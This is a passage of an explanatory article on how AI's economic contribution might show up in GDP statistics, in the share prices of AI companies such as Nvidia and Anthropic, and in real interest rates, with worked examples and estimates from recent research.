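*Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) reports that 55% of people in the United States used generative AI by August 2025. Many chatbots are free, and households' use of them adds nothing to consumption. If a company rents servers to run a free chatbot, the rent is a business cost, or intermediate input, and does not count as final spending. Advertisers' payments to the company are excluded for the same reason.

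Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues have proposed a supplementary measure, GDP-B, that includes the benefits of new and free goods. Researchers can estimate these benefits by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give up a product for a month. If 100 million Americans would each require $20 a month to give up a free chatbot, the chatbot would be worth $24 billion a year to them. That is less than 0.1% of US GDP, so even counting all of it would barely raise growth in the year the chatbot appeared.

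GDP-B would make more difference for something like the free AI doctor mentioned earlier, which would replace services that people now spend a lot on. Soto and colleagues refer to Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz's *Making AI Count* (2025) for a more detailed analysis of the difficulties of measuring AI.

### Korinek and McKelvey's estimate

Korinek and McKelvey (2026) try to measure AI output directly in *Measuring the AI Economy*. They start from projections of how much electricity US AI data centres use. From the power consumption of each type of chip, they work out how many hours the chips ran, then multiply those hours by the price of renting that type. This gives an estimate of spending on computing power that includes companies' use of their own chips.

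| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing | $37 billion | $90 billion | $219 billion |
| Computing power, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip | 1.1 million | 3.4 million | 10.7 million |
| Nominal AI GDP | $42 billion | $102 billion | $251 billion |
| Real AI GDP, in 2023 dollars | $42 billion | $1.1 trillion | $31.2 trillion |

Spending grew by more than 140% a year. Computing power grew faster, by more than 200% a year, because newer chips do more for the same money. The rest of the estimate depends on how much better AI models became. Korinek and McKelvey assume that companies use half of their computing power for inference (running finished models for users) and half for training and research.

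One deflator for inference uses weekly prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many AI models. It groups the models by their scores on standard tests, takes the cheapest model in each group and combines the monthly price changes in a chained Fisher index. At a given level of performance, the price of a token (a word or part of a word) fell by about 97% a year, so a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens as a year earlier. But models' answers to test questions also became about 2.2 times as long each year. Dividing 35 by 2.2 gives about 16 times as much useful output per dollar, which is a price fall of 94% a year.

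Spending on inference rose 2.4-fold each year, and multiplying that by 16 gives a 39-fold increase in inference output. Computing power for training roughly tripled each year, and better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by about two-thirds, so training output grew about ninefold. Inference and training each account for half of spending, so total AI output grew about 24-fold, or by almost 2,300% a year.

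Korinek and McKelvey convert AI output into "AI GDP" by imagining that all AI data centres and laboratories are on an island. The island imports electricity and labour, exports AI services to the human economy and invests in new models. In 2025 it produced about $110 billion of training and $164 billion of AI services, and imported about $23 billion of electricity and labour. Its nominal GDP was therefore about $250 billion, similar to the revenue of US passenger airlines. Chip purchases don't affect this total because they count as both imports and investment. Real AI GDP grew by about 2,600% a year, slightly faster than output, because imports grew more slowly than production.

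Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, and the AI company Anthropic has a stake in how large people think the AI economy is. The paper states that he did this work in his roles at the University of Virginia and the Peterson Institute for International Economics. He did most of it before joining Anthropic, according to Import AI, a newsletter by the company's co-founder Jack Clark.

### How much of it could be missing from GDP

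These growth rates are a poor measure of prosperity. At 2023 prices, AI GDP in 2025 was about $31 trillion, roughly as much as the whole US economy produced that year, but AI had not doubled American output. Most of the 2025 AI output existed only because it cost far less than it would have in 2023, so valuing it at 2023 prices overstates its worth.

Korinek and McKelvey also calculate an upper bound for the effect on US GDP. If every improvement in AI quality led to an equal improvement in final goods and services, real growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. The US economy usually grows by 2% or 3% a year, so an extra 4 points would have been obvious.

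The upper bound is sensitive to how often statisticians update the weights, as in the tutoring example, which used the same changes in price and spending. Spending on AI computing rose from about 0.3% of US GDP in 2024 to 0.7% in 2025. If the figures were chained continuously, the contribution to growth would be roughly the average share multiplied by the natural logarithm of the 24-fold increase:

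0.5% × ln 24 ≈ 1.6%

So with continuous chaining, even perfect quality adjustment might add less than half of the 4 points.

The real contribution was probably much smaller still. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that test scores are an uncertain guide to economic value. Some people use powerful models for tasks a weaker model could do equally well, and others use AI where it makes little difference. According to the blog Conversable Economist, extra speed and power may also be worth little to users beyond a certain point.

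The deflator may also exaggerate the fall in prices that customers experience, because it tracks the cheapest model at each performance level. A company that keeps using a more expensive model, out of habit or trust in the supplier, does not get the full saving. The index also leaves out the benefit of a new performance level in the month it first appears, which understates the fall.

The equal split between training and inference is also a guess, based on anecdotal accounts. The same method would give annual growth in AI output of about 1,500% if a quarter of spending went to inference, and about 3,000% if three-quarters did. The split matters less than the deflator because growth stays above 1,000% throughout this range.

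Nominal AI GDP is uncertain for other reasons. Korinek and McKelvey do not observe revenue from AI services, so they assume it is 1.5 times the cost of inference. They also hold the rental price of each chip constant over time. A calculation from global chip sales gives faster growth in spending, at 291% in 2024 and 166% in 2025. Because it covers the whole world, it does not contradict the US estimate, but it does not confirm the exact US growth rates either.

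### The earlier debate about mismeasurement

Economists had similar worries about information technology. In 1987, Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Highfill and Samuels report that economists took about 13 years to agree that information technology was contributing a lot to growth. By then, economists attributed more than a quarter of US growth since the mid-1990s to producing and investing in it.

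Chained indexes, the new treatment of software and improved price indexes for computers helped to resolve the puzzle. But better statistics were only part of the explanation, because people were also making and using more computers.

Measurement errors can be large for a single product. Korinek and McKelvey cite Jerry Hausman's finding that the official price index for US telecommunications overstated inflation by about 2.3 percentage points a year because it was slow to include mobile phones. Later research found that official statistics also understated how quickly semiconductor prices were falling.

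These errors did not explain why productivity growth slowed in the 21st century. David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf (2016) and Chad Syverson (2017) examined whether growth only appeared to slow because the accounts missed value from the internet and other digital products. They concluded that mismeasurement was real but too small to explain the slowdown, and that it did not match the pattern of slowdowns across countries.

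Korinek and McKelvey accept this conclusion and do not claim that errors in measuring AI are now large enough to change headline GDP much. They argue that AI could be different in future because it might replace human labour. Computers and the internet mostly helped people do things, so people's time and attention limited the gains. AI that can work without people would not have that limit.

This is a good reason not to assume that future errors will be as small as past ones, but it is not evidence of a large error today, since most AI in use in 2025 still needed people to supervise it or act on its answers.

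### When buyers compare AI with workers

Korinek and McKelvey use the same argument to predict that AI might suddenly show up in headline GDP. At present, buyers can compare each AI model with a newer and cheaper one, so prices fall almost as quickly as quality-adjusted output rises. If AI could do most jobs, employers would compare its price with wages instead. While there was too little computing power to replace every worker they wanted to replace, they might pay nearly as much for an hour of AI work as for an hour of human work.

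If AI output grew 24-fold in a year while its price stayed the same, spending on AI computing would rise from $219 billion to about $5.3 trillion, or from 0.7% to about 17% of the US economy's 2025 output. A sector that had been smaller than many ordinary industries would become one of the largest in the national accounts.

This could happen only if companies found uses for all the extra output within a year, which the slow adoption described earlier makes doubtful. Prices would also have to stop falling while supply grew very quickly. Competition between AI companies would push prices down, and part of the growth in output comes from algorithms that make AI cheaper to run. However, Korinek and McKelvey point out that computing prices have recently been rising and that businesses are rapidly increasing their use of AI tools, so prices for AI services may already be under less downward pressure.

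Higher spending on AI would not necessarily raise real GDP. If an employer replaced a worker with an AI that did the same job for the same price, and the worker did not find another job, output would not change. GDP would accelerate only if AI added to human labour, or if displaced workers produced something else.

In *Import AI*, Clark compared Korinek to someone watching a film who knows there is a shark in the water while the swimmers notice nothing. One reader replied that GDP is a trailing indicator and was never meant to give advance warning. Korinek and McKelvey want statisticians to leave headline GDP unchanged and publish separate accounts for AI, covering measures such as spending on computing and the amount of computing power in use. These accounts could show the sector's capacity growing while its prices were still falling. Korinek and McKelvey warn that such accounts take time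 to build, and that decades passed between the first proposal to count research as investment and its adoption.

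## How the market value of AI companies relates to the growth they cause

Share prices are available every trading day, while separate national accounts for AI could take years to build. But share prices reflect expected profits rather than past growth, so they can give early warning of a takeoff only if investors expect one and expect shareholders to keep some of the gains.

### The valuation formula

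The simplest formula for the value *V* of a company is

*V* = profit / (*r* − *g*)

where profit means next year's profit, *r* is the discount rate and *g* is the rate at which investors expect profit to grow forever. The formula adds up all future profits at their discounted values and assumes that the company pays out everything it earns.

| Next year's profit | Discount rate | Expected growth of profit | Value |
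|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 8% | 4% | $2.5 trillion |
| $100 billion | 8% | 6% | $5 trillion |
| $100 billion | 10% | 6% | $2.5 trillion |

Raising expected growth from 4% to 6% doubles the company's value, although the company has not produced anything more. If the discount rate then rises from 8% to 10%, the value falls back to $2.5 trillion, even though investors still expect the faster growth. This could easily happen in a takeoff, because expectations of faster economic growth tend to raise interest rates. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) described a worldwide fall in AI shares that October and named rising bond yields as one reason investors were cautious.

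The formula works only if *r* is larger than *g*. At a discount rate of 8%, profits that grew by 30% a year forever would be worth an infinite amount. Investors who expect a takeoff therefore have to guess when the fast growth will end, and they have no earlier example to guide them.

### A takeoff that investors foresee

Suppose a company will earn $100 billion next year, its profit grows by 4% a year and the discount rate is 8%. In ten years a takeoff will multiply its profit by ten, after which growth will return to 4%. The company's value depends on what investors believe beforehand.

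| | Nobody expects the takeoff | Investors give it a 10% chance | Investors are certain of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value today | $2.5 trillion | $4.0 trillion | $17.9 trillion |
| Value just before the takeoff | $3.7 trillion | $7.0 trillion | $37 trillion |
| Value just after | $37 trillion | $37 trillion | $37 trillion |

If investors learn for certain that a takeoff is coming, the market value of AI companies rises sevenfold immediately, ten years before profits change. Over the next decade it grows by about 7.5% a year, which is unremarkable for a share price, and it does not jump when the takeoff arrives. If nobody expects the takeoff, the value rises tenfold on the day it arrives, without any earlier sign.

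Investors are more likely to be unsure whether a takeoff will happen. A 10% chance of one raises the company's value from $2.5 trillion to $4.0 trillion, but raising expected profit growth from 4% to 5.5% would have the same effect without a takeoff. The price is also a poor guide to timing. If investors were certain that the takeoff would come in five years instead of ten, the company's value today would be less than a fifth higher, at $21.1 trillion instead of $17.9 trillion, even though the shorter wait would matter greatly to anyone working on AI safety.

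### Who keeps the gains

Even if investors foresee a takeoff, AI companies may keep little of the value it creates. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created in the second half of the twentieth century. Competition passed most of the rest on to customers.

Suppose AI adds $10 trillion a year to world output. If AI companies keep 2% of that as profit, they earn $200 billion a year, which is worth $5 trillion when *r* − *g* is 4%. If they keep 20%, the same growth is worth $50 trillion to their shareholders. An AI industry with a market value of $5 trillion could therefore be adding $10 trillion a year to the economy or only $1 trillion.

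Nordhaus's figure is an average over many kinds of innovation, and AI companies might keep a larger share of the value they create if only a few of them could afford to train the best models. The evidence so far is mixed. *Can the Market Absorb Three Trillion-Dollar IPOs?* (Gee, 2026), a memo to investors, lists five families of freely downloadable models that match or beat the leading companies' models on many public tests. Gee estimates that a business running such a model on its own computers pays 70 to 500 times less per token. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus model by 67% in November 2025. But Gee thinks the leading companies are still ahead in areas such as professional software development, which gives customers a reason to pay more.

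Suppliers can take much of the remaining gain. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, more than six times Anthropic's revenue for the first half of the year. If chips stopped being scarce and electricity became the bottleneck, power companies and owners of land with a good grid connection could charge more and take some of Nvidia's share.

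AI might also destroy the advantage that makes a supplier valuable. *Finance and AI Timelines*, a forum post written when Nvidia was worth $2.5 trillion, argues that the company would be worthless in a world with AGI. Nvidia designs chips but pays other companies to make them, and an AGI could do the designing. "Worthless" is probably too strong, since Nvidia would still have its contracts with manufacturers and the software its customers rely on. Still, a takeoff could lower the value of the company that investors most often buy to bet on AI.

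Companies that use AI can also keep part of the gain, at least until their competitors adopt AI too. An insurer that halves the cost of handling claims may earn higher profits for a few years and then have to cut its premiums. Its share price would rise and then fall, even though it remained more productive.

A rise in the whole stock market can understate the growth an AI company causes, because the companies it displaces lose value. If an AI company gains $500 billion in market value and the outsourcing firms it displaces lose $400 billion, the market rises by only $100 billion. The AI company's own value can overstate growth, because a company can profit without causing any. For example, an AI system that writes better advertisements may only help its user win customers from a rival that sells an identical product.

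Governments also take a share of profits. If a government raised its tax on profits from 21% to 50%, a company with $100 billion in pre-tax profit would keep $50 billion instead of $79 billion. With the same discount rate and expected growth, its value would fall by 37%, regardless of what happened to output. Regulation that limited what AI companies could sell would also lower their value, and in extreme cases shareholders might lose their claim.

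### What the companies were worth in late 2026

Nvidia was worth $3.35 trillion when markets closed on 4 December 2026, according to Mint's *Google surpasses Nvidia in market cap*. It lost about $281 billion in value that day after announcing a delay to its quarterly filing because of "material weaknesses" in its internal controls. The weaknesses concerned the reporting of possible conflicts of interest inside the company and had no obvious connection to demand for AI.

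Nvidia's value had moved even more on 23 November. Sputnik's *Nvidia Market Cap Adds Almost $1Trln After Huang's Return* (2026) reported that its shares rose 31% when its board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, adding $954 billion to its value. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but its figures for the share price and market value are consistent with Mint's. The gain equalled about 3% of a year's US output but was not itself output, since it came from investors changing their minds about who would run the company.

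Private companies have no daily price, so outsiders learn their value only when they raise money, at a price negotiated with a few large investors. Gee adds that some of these investors pay partly in computing power or attach conditions, such as a promise to list on the stock market. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to raise $30 billion at a value of $900 billion. By early October, potential buyers thought it might be worth as much as $2 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). They lowered this to about $1.5 trillion or slightly less after the company briefed them on its finances. When the Nasdaq 100 index of large, mostly technology companies fell by 6.4% on 5 November, some potential buyers were considering a value of $1.1 trillion. Nobody had reported a setback in AI research large enough to explain the fall of almost half from $2 trillion.

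Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) called it the first publicly traded frontier AI company, although Google's parent, Alphabet, also develops leading models and has been listed since 2004. Anthropic sold shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at about $97.

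At the closing price, Anthropic's existing shares were worth $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion including shares that employees and others had a right to receive later. The headlines about a $2 trillion company were based on the larger count. OpenAI had not yet listed and was reportedly considering doing so in 2027.

| Company | Market value | Revenue | Quality of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $3.35 trillion on 4 December 2026 | $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026, up 103% in a year | Value from market data; revenue from the company's own release, before the delayed filing |
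| Anthropic | $1.3 trillion to $1.8 trillion on 19 November 2026 | $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 | Value from a market price; revenue from a legal prospectus |
| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion sought in a funding round, before counting the new money | $50 billion a year, at the October 2026 rate | Unnamed sources for both |

The OpenAI revenue figure is the least reliable because it comes from one of two people who spoke to Reuters in October. Axios, also citing unnamed sources, had reported annual recurring revenue of nearly $70 billion in September, which matches the level OpenAI was said to expect by the end of the year.

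Anthropic's figures are much more reliable, because US law makes companies liable for false statements in a prospectus, but they still need careful reading. The headline of *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) gives a net loss of $80.7 billion for six months. Investors' optimism produced almost all of this loss, mostly through notes that could be converted into Anthropic shares. As the company's value rose, so did the value of what it owed the noteholders, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. The operating loss, which excludes these changes, was only $693 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*.

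### What these prices imply about a takeoff

Anthropic's value in November 2026 was high compared with its revenue, but it could be justified without a takeoff. To earn investors 10% a year without paying dividends, a company worth $1.8 trillion in 2026 would have to be worth $4.7 trillion in 2036. If its profits then grew by 4% a year, it would need about $280 billion in annual profit to justify that value at the same 10% return. With a 30% profit margin, that would require revenue of about $930 billion.

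That is almost 30 times Anthropic's annual rate of revenue in the first half of 2026. Growth on this scale has little precedent for a single business. Gee cites a study by Michael Mauboussin and Dan Callahan of OpenAI's forecast that its revenue would rise from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $145 billion in 2029. They found no case of such fast growth over five years in about 18,900 historical observations of US companies with initial revenue of $2 billion to $5 billion. But $930 billion is less than 1% of the world's annual output, so Anthropic could meet its investors' expectations while world output kept growing by 3% a year.

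The same price could also reflect a small chance that the company will be worth far more. *Finance and AI Timelines* supposes that transformative AGI would be worth tens or hundreds of trillions of dollars to the company that built it. A company with a 2% chance of being worth $90 trillion and a 98% chance of being worth nothing has an expected value of $1.8 trillion.

The post tried to separate these explanations by comparing companies. At the time, OpenAI was worth about $260 billion, Anthropic $61.5 billion and Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that had promised to sell nothing before superintelligence, $32 billion. According to the post, there was no reason to think OpenAI was four times as likely as Anthropic to build AGI. But OpenAI had a much better-known consumer product, so the post concluded that investors were mainly betting on ordinary profits like Google's and Facebook's.

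Anthropic has since caught up with OpenAI, which shows that the consumer brand was less decisive than assumed in the post. This still fits the post's broader argument, because Anthropic's sales to businesses grew extremely quickly. But according to the post, Anthropic also seemed to lead in AI for writing software, which could be the shortest route to AGI. Investors who believed that would have bid up Anthropic's shares too, so the comparison does not settle what investors expected.

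### Revenue as a substitute

Revenue avoids some of these problems because it depends on what customers pay now, not on the discount rate or guesses about profits in 2036. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, included revenue among the projections in its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* so that readers could later compare them with events. According to *Finance and AI Timelines*, the scenario had OpenAI reaching a value of $1 trillion within about a year on revenue of $26 billion. In autumn 2026, OpenAI was seeking a slightly higher value, and its reported revenue was about twice the scenario's figure. This gives some support to the scenario's financial forecasts, but it does not show that AI research is on the scenario's schedule.

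AI Futures has also considered a rough way to forecast AGI by extending the trend in AI revenue until it approaches the size of the world economy. The result depends almost entirely on the assumed growth rate. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times its revenue a year earlier. At that pace, its revenue would pass $100 trillion a year, about the size of world output, in roughly three years. If its revenue only doubled each year, that would take 11 to 12 years.

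One objection to extrapolating AI revenue is that any business growing faster than the economy would eventually overtake it if the trend continued. A restaurant chain growing by 15% a year would do so within a few decades, but its past growth alone is no reason to expect this. The objection is weaker for AI once revenue is large, because AI could in principle do most kinds of work. If AI companies were earning several trillion dollars a year from customers who had a choice, AI would probably be doing a substantial part of the world's office work. Current revenue is better evidence than extrapolated revenue, but it is still far below that level.

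AI companies' annualized revenue figures are also easily mistaken for a year's sales. Gee explains that OpenAI multiplies its revenue over four weeks by 13, while Anthropic does the same for usage fees and multiplies monthly subscription revenue by 12. The results fairly describe a company's current pace of sales, but a growing company will have earned less over the previous year. For example, a company whose four-week revenue grows by 10% each period and has just reached $1 billion would announce annualized revenue of $13 billion, having earned only $7.8 billion over the previous year.

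Some of the demand for AI may depend on companies selling it at a loss. Gee compares AI companies to Uber, whose investors subsidized rides and so created demand that shrank when fares rose. Money also circulates between AI companies and their suppliers. A chipmaker or cloud company invests in an AI company, which promises to buy its chips or computing power. The supplier's revenue and then its share price rise, so it can afford to invest again. In addition to its public offering, Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares privately to seven companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, and it has committed to spend nearly $900 billion on computing. Gee does not consider these arrangements improper, but warns that adding up all the announced investments greatly overstates how much new money has entered the industry. Adding up revenues has a similar effect, because the price of one chip can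 be counted in Nvidia's revenue, then a cloud company's and then an AI company's.

Revenue can also understate progress. When prices fall, revenue grows much more slowly than AI output, as in Korinek and McKelvey's estimates. Developers also earn no revenue from AI that they use only for their own research.

### Booms without a takeoff

Share prices can rise enormously on expectations that turn out to be wrong. People usually ask whether high prices reflect real prospects or a bubble. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) describes a third possibility, in which the technology is real and the prices are too high, but the boom still changes the economy permanently.

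In his model, companies invest more when *q*, the ratio of their equipment's market value to its replacement cost, is high. AI equipment does work that people used to do, so as companies install more of it, more income goes to the owners of capital. These owners save a larger share of their income as they become richer, which lowers interest rates and makes it easier to sustain a large stock of equipment.

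This feedback allows the economy to settle at either a low or a high level of AI equipment, with a threshold between them. If the economy starts at the low level and investors value the equipment correctly, they never invest enough to cross the threshold. They cross it only if they temporarily expect too much.

Caballero assumes that investors believe AI equipment will earn an extra return *x*, which it does not in fact earn. As disappointing evidence arrives, the belief fades according to

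*x*(*t*) = *x*(0) / (1 + *ht*)

where *t* is time and *h* measures how quickly investors learn at the start. If they begin by expecting an extra 4% a year and *h* is 0.5, they expect an extra 2% after two years and 1% after six. The outcome is a race. If the economy crosses the threshold before the belief becomes too weak to support the investment, prices come down but the equipment remains, and wages end up permanently higher. If the belief fades too soon, prices crash and the economy gradually returns to where it began.

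The value of *q* is the same in both of the states where the economy can settle, and is high only during the transition. Share prices rise and later fall whether the boom succeeds or fails, so neither movement in AI shares would prove whether AI had transformed the economy or would do so.

The model shows that such a path is possible, but it does not show that the world is on it. Caballero describes his numbers as illustrative and does not fit them to data. The model also leaves out several ways a crash could do harm. Its workers own no shares, and nobody loses a job in a recession, so wages never fall below their starting level even when the boom fails. The model also does not describe a takeoff in the sense of growth that keeps accelerating, because output eventually settles at a higher level. Caballero's more general point does not depend on these details. He cites work by Ľuboš Pástor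 and Pietro Veronesi, who showed that prices can rise and then fall as investors learn about a new technology, even if it is a real advance.

The dot-com boom is the best-known example. The Nasdaq Composite more than quintupled between early 1995 and March 2000, then lost 78% of its value by October 2002. At a discount rate of 8%, the valuation formula gives a fall of that size if investors make a modest cut to their forecast of long-run profit growth, from 7% to 3.5%.

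The dot-com boom was a correct signal that the internet would become important but a false signal of explosive growth, because the US economy grew by only a little over 4% a year in the late 1990s. The crash was also misleading. Amazon's shares fell by more than 90%, but people kept buying more online every year. Cisco, which made much of the equipment that connected the internet and was briefly the world's most valuable company, took about 25 years to regain its highest share price, even though traffic over its equipment had grown enormously by then.

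A crash could also delay the growth that investors had expected. *Finance and AI Timelines* predicts that if share prices fell for a long time, investors would press AI companies to make profits. The companies would move people and computing power from research to ordinary products, such as automated customer service, which would slow progress towards AGI. One reader doubted that OpenAI's investors could insist on this. Another pointed out that large, profitable companies such as Google could continue the research anyway. If the post is right, high share prices help to cause a takeoff as well as predict it, so they are harder to treat as independent evidence of one.

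### Why market value is still useful

Despite these problems, the main advantage of share prices is that they react quickly to news about the future. Nvidia's value changed within hours of the news about its filing. If investors became convinced that AI would replace most office workers in 2032, the share prices of AI companies, their suppliers and the businesses they were likely to harm would change at once.

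Share prices are also expensive to manipulate. An AI company can publish a flattering estimate of how much research its models do, and it loses little if the estimate is wrong. To hold up the price of a company worth $3 trillion, someone would have to keep buying shares for more than other investors thought they were worth, and would probably lose a great deal of money. Investors with good information also have a reason to act on it, because they can profit by buying shares that are priced too low.

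This works less well when few shares are available. Anthropic offered only about 7% of its existing shares, and the research firm Intropic estimated that index funds would buy up to 30% of those by the end of the year. Index funds buy whatever is in the index they follow, without judging each company's prospects. Gee gives the example of Tesla, whose shares rose by 70% in the five weeks between the announcement that it would join the S&P 500 and the day it joined, while the index rose by 2.5%.

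Companies that list on the stock market must also disclose facts that are useful whatever the share price does. Anthropic's prospectus shows that more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months, up from about 950 a year earlier. They included more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. The five biggest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue. These figures are direct evidence of how quickly and widely businesses are adopting AI, and Anthropic will have to keep publishing accounts every quarter.

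Comparing share prices across several groups of companies can also rule out some explanations. A lower discount rate would tend to raise most shares together, and news about one chief executive would mainly affect one company. If investors came to expect AI to replace human labour on a large scale, chipmakers and power companies would probably rise while businesses that sell routine office work fell. That pattern would be much better evidence of such an expectation than a high price for Nvidia alone, but it could appear whether investors expected the change to take two years or twenty.

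## What interest rates should show, and what they have shown

AI companies' share prices depend on both forecasts of their profits and the discount rate investors apply to those profits. A government bond pays a fixed amount, so its price depends mostly on how much people want money in the future compared with money now. If investors expected AI to make everyone rich, or to kill everyone, that preference should change even for people who own no AI shares.

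The relevant rate is the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation. Some governments sell bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices. The yield on these bonds, which is the annual return to a buyer who holds them until they mature, is a fairly direct measure of the real rate. In the United States, these bonds are called Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities, or TIPS.

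### Why riches and extinction both raise rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that real interest rates would rise if investors expected advanced AI either to raise world growth above 30% a year or to cause human extinction. In both cases people would have less reason to save, because an extra dollar is worth less to someone who is already rich and has no value to someone who has died.

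Suppose the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to how much a person already consumes, and that people discount next year by 1% out of impatience. Someone who expects to consume 30% more next year values a dollar received then at 0.99/1.30, or 76 cents today. She will lend a dollar only if she gets back at least $1.31, a real interest rate of 31%. If she instead expects growth of 1% and a 10% chance that everyone will die during the year, next year's dollar is worth 0.99 × 0.90/1.01, or 88 cents, and she will want a rate of about 13%.

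For small changes, the rule is approximately

*r* ≈ *ρ* + *γg* + *p*

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is impatience, *g* is expected growth in consumption per person and *p* is the yearly chance of extinction. The parameter *γ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. It is 1 in the example, and economists usually choose a value between 0.5 and 5.

| Expected growth | Yearly chance of extinction | Real interest rate, with *γ* = 1 |
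|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 2% |
| 30% | 0 | 31% |
| 1% | 1% | 3% |
| 1% | 10% | 13% |

A long-term rate is roughly the average of the yearly rates investors expect over the life of the bond. If investors were sure growth would stay at 1% for 20 years and then jump to 30%, the ten-year rate would still be 2%, but the 30-year rate would be nearly 12%. Unlike a share price, the rates on bonds of different lengths could therefore show when investors expected a takeoff.

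In slides for the Bank of England, Anton Korinek reaches a similar conclusion from the production side, setting the real interest rate under AGI equal to the output of a unit of machine capital minus wear. In the earlier example of robots that each produce two robots' worth of output a year and wear out at 10%, the real rate would be 190%. Nobody would lend to a government at 2% if they could safely earn so much more by buying robots.

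### When a takeoff is only possible

Real investors would be unsure whether a takeoff was coming, which weakens the signal considerably. If they think there is a 20% chance that within 30 years people will be either extinct or so rich that another dollar is almost worthless, a bond that pays out in 30 years loses about 20% of its value. If that chance is *P*, the 30-year rate rises by −ln(1 − *P*)/30.

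| Chance of riches or extinction within 30 years | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2 points |
| 20% | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 7.7 points |

*AGI and the EMH* (2023), an earlier essay by Chow and colleagues, argued that because real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low, either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly underestimating it. ("EMH" is the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know.) The table suggests a weaker conclusion. Low rates are hard to reconcile with investors being nearly certain of a takeoff, but a one-in-five chance changes rates by less than a percentage point, which other influences could easily hide.

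Uncertainty can even cause interest rates to fall when expected growth rises. A worker might think AI is equally likely to raise her income by 30% next year or cut it by 20%. Her expected income growth is 5%, but a dollar would be worth much more to her after a pay cut than after a raise, so she wants to save in case of the cut. With the same preferences as before, she would lend at a real rate of about zero, although she would want 2% if she were sure of 1% growth.

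Economists call this precautionary saving. In the formula, it subtracts *γ*²*v*/2 from the interest rate, where *v* is the variance of growth.

### The evidence from 89 countries

Interest rates are evidence of growth expectations only if the two move together in practice. Earlier studies often found a weak or negative relationship. Chow and colleagues think this is partly due to poor measurement, because most researchers estimated real interest rates by subtracting an inflation forecast based on past inflation from the yields on ordinary bonds. When inflation is falling quickly, such forecasts are too high. In September 2023, US inflation over the previous year was 3.7%, but professional forecasters expected only 2.7% over the next year.

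Chow and colleagues' dataset covers 89 countries. They measure real interest rates with inflation-linked bonds where these exist, and elsewhere subtract professional forecasters' ten-year inflation expectations from nominal rates. They also adjust for the risk that a government will default. Real rates tend to be higher when forecasters expect faster growth. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher long-term real rates were followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. To test whether higher expected growth causes real rates to rise, they look at bursts of valuable patents, which raise expected growth for reasons that have little to do with interest rates. Real rates rose after these bursts.

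They use long-term rates because higher rates can accompany slower growth over a year or two. When a central bank raises interest rates, it slows the economy.

The evidence supports the direction of the effect better than its size. Many of the 10- to 20-year periods overlap, so there are far fewer independent observations than points on the graph. The main regressions also leave out the largest jumps in growth forecasts and interest rates, though the estimated effects keep the same sign when Chow and colleagues include them. No country in the data has had a growth forecast of 30% a year, so applying the relationship to a takeoff means extrapolating far beyond the data.

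### Whether investors would act on the belief

Interest rates can reflect only the beliefs of people who trade bonds. Chow and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 64% of European economists chose the answer that AI would raise global growth to between 4% and 6% over the next decade, though many commented that they expected a smaller increase. The other 36% expected no change. If pension funds and insurers think similarly, bond yields will barely reflect the much faster growth that many AI researchers expect. In March 2026, Halperin discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not yet visible in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

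A minority with better information could still move the price if it could bet enough money. To bet on higher rates, an investor can borrow a long-term bond, sell it and hope to buy it back for less. At a real yield of 2%, a bond that pays $100 in 30 years costs $55. If the yield rises to 3%, the price falls to $41 and the investor makes $14. If the yield falls to 1%, the price rises to $74 and she loses $19. Losses like this could use up her money in 2030, even if she is right that a takeoff will happen in 2040.

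An investor who bets on extinction also has to collect before it happens. She can profit if others come to share her fear while everyone is alive. Otherwise, she gains only by borrowing and spending in the meantime, and few banks will lend a household much against its income in 2050. Many people might also respond to a risk of extinction by planning as if they will survive, because their plans matter only if they do.

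Even investors who expect growth and can trade on it might want to save more. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has modelled how expectations of AI could raise or lower interest rates. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households expect AI to take over work and the richest households to control most of the AI. Competition for this future income pushes interest rates up before AI arrives. His 2026 paper gives the opposite result, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the rate on safe bonds falls to almost zero and the extra return on shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. This would also answer Korinek's argument, because a high return on machines need not raise the return on safe bonds if owning machines is risky enough.

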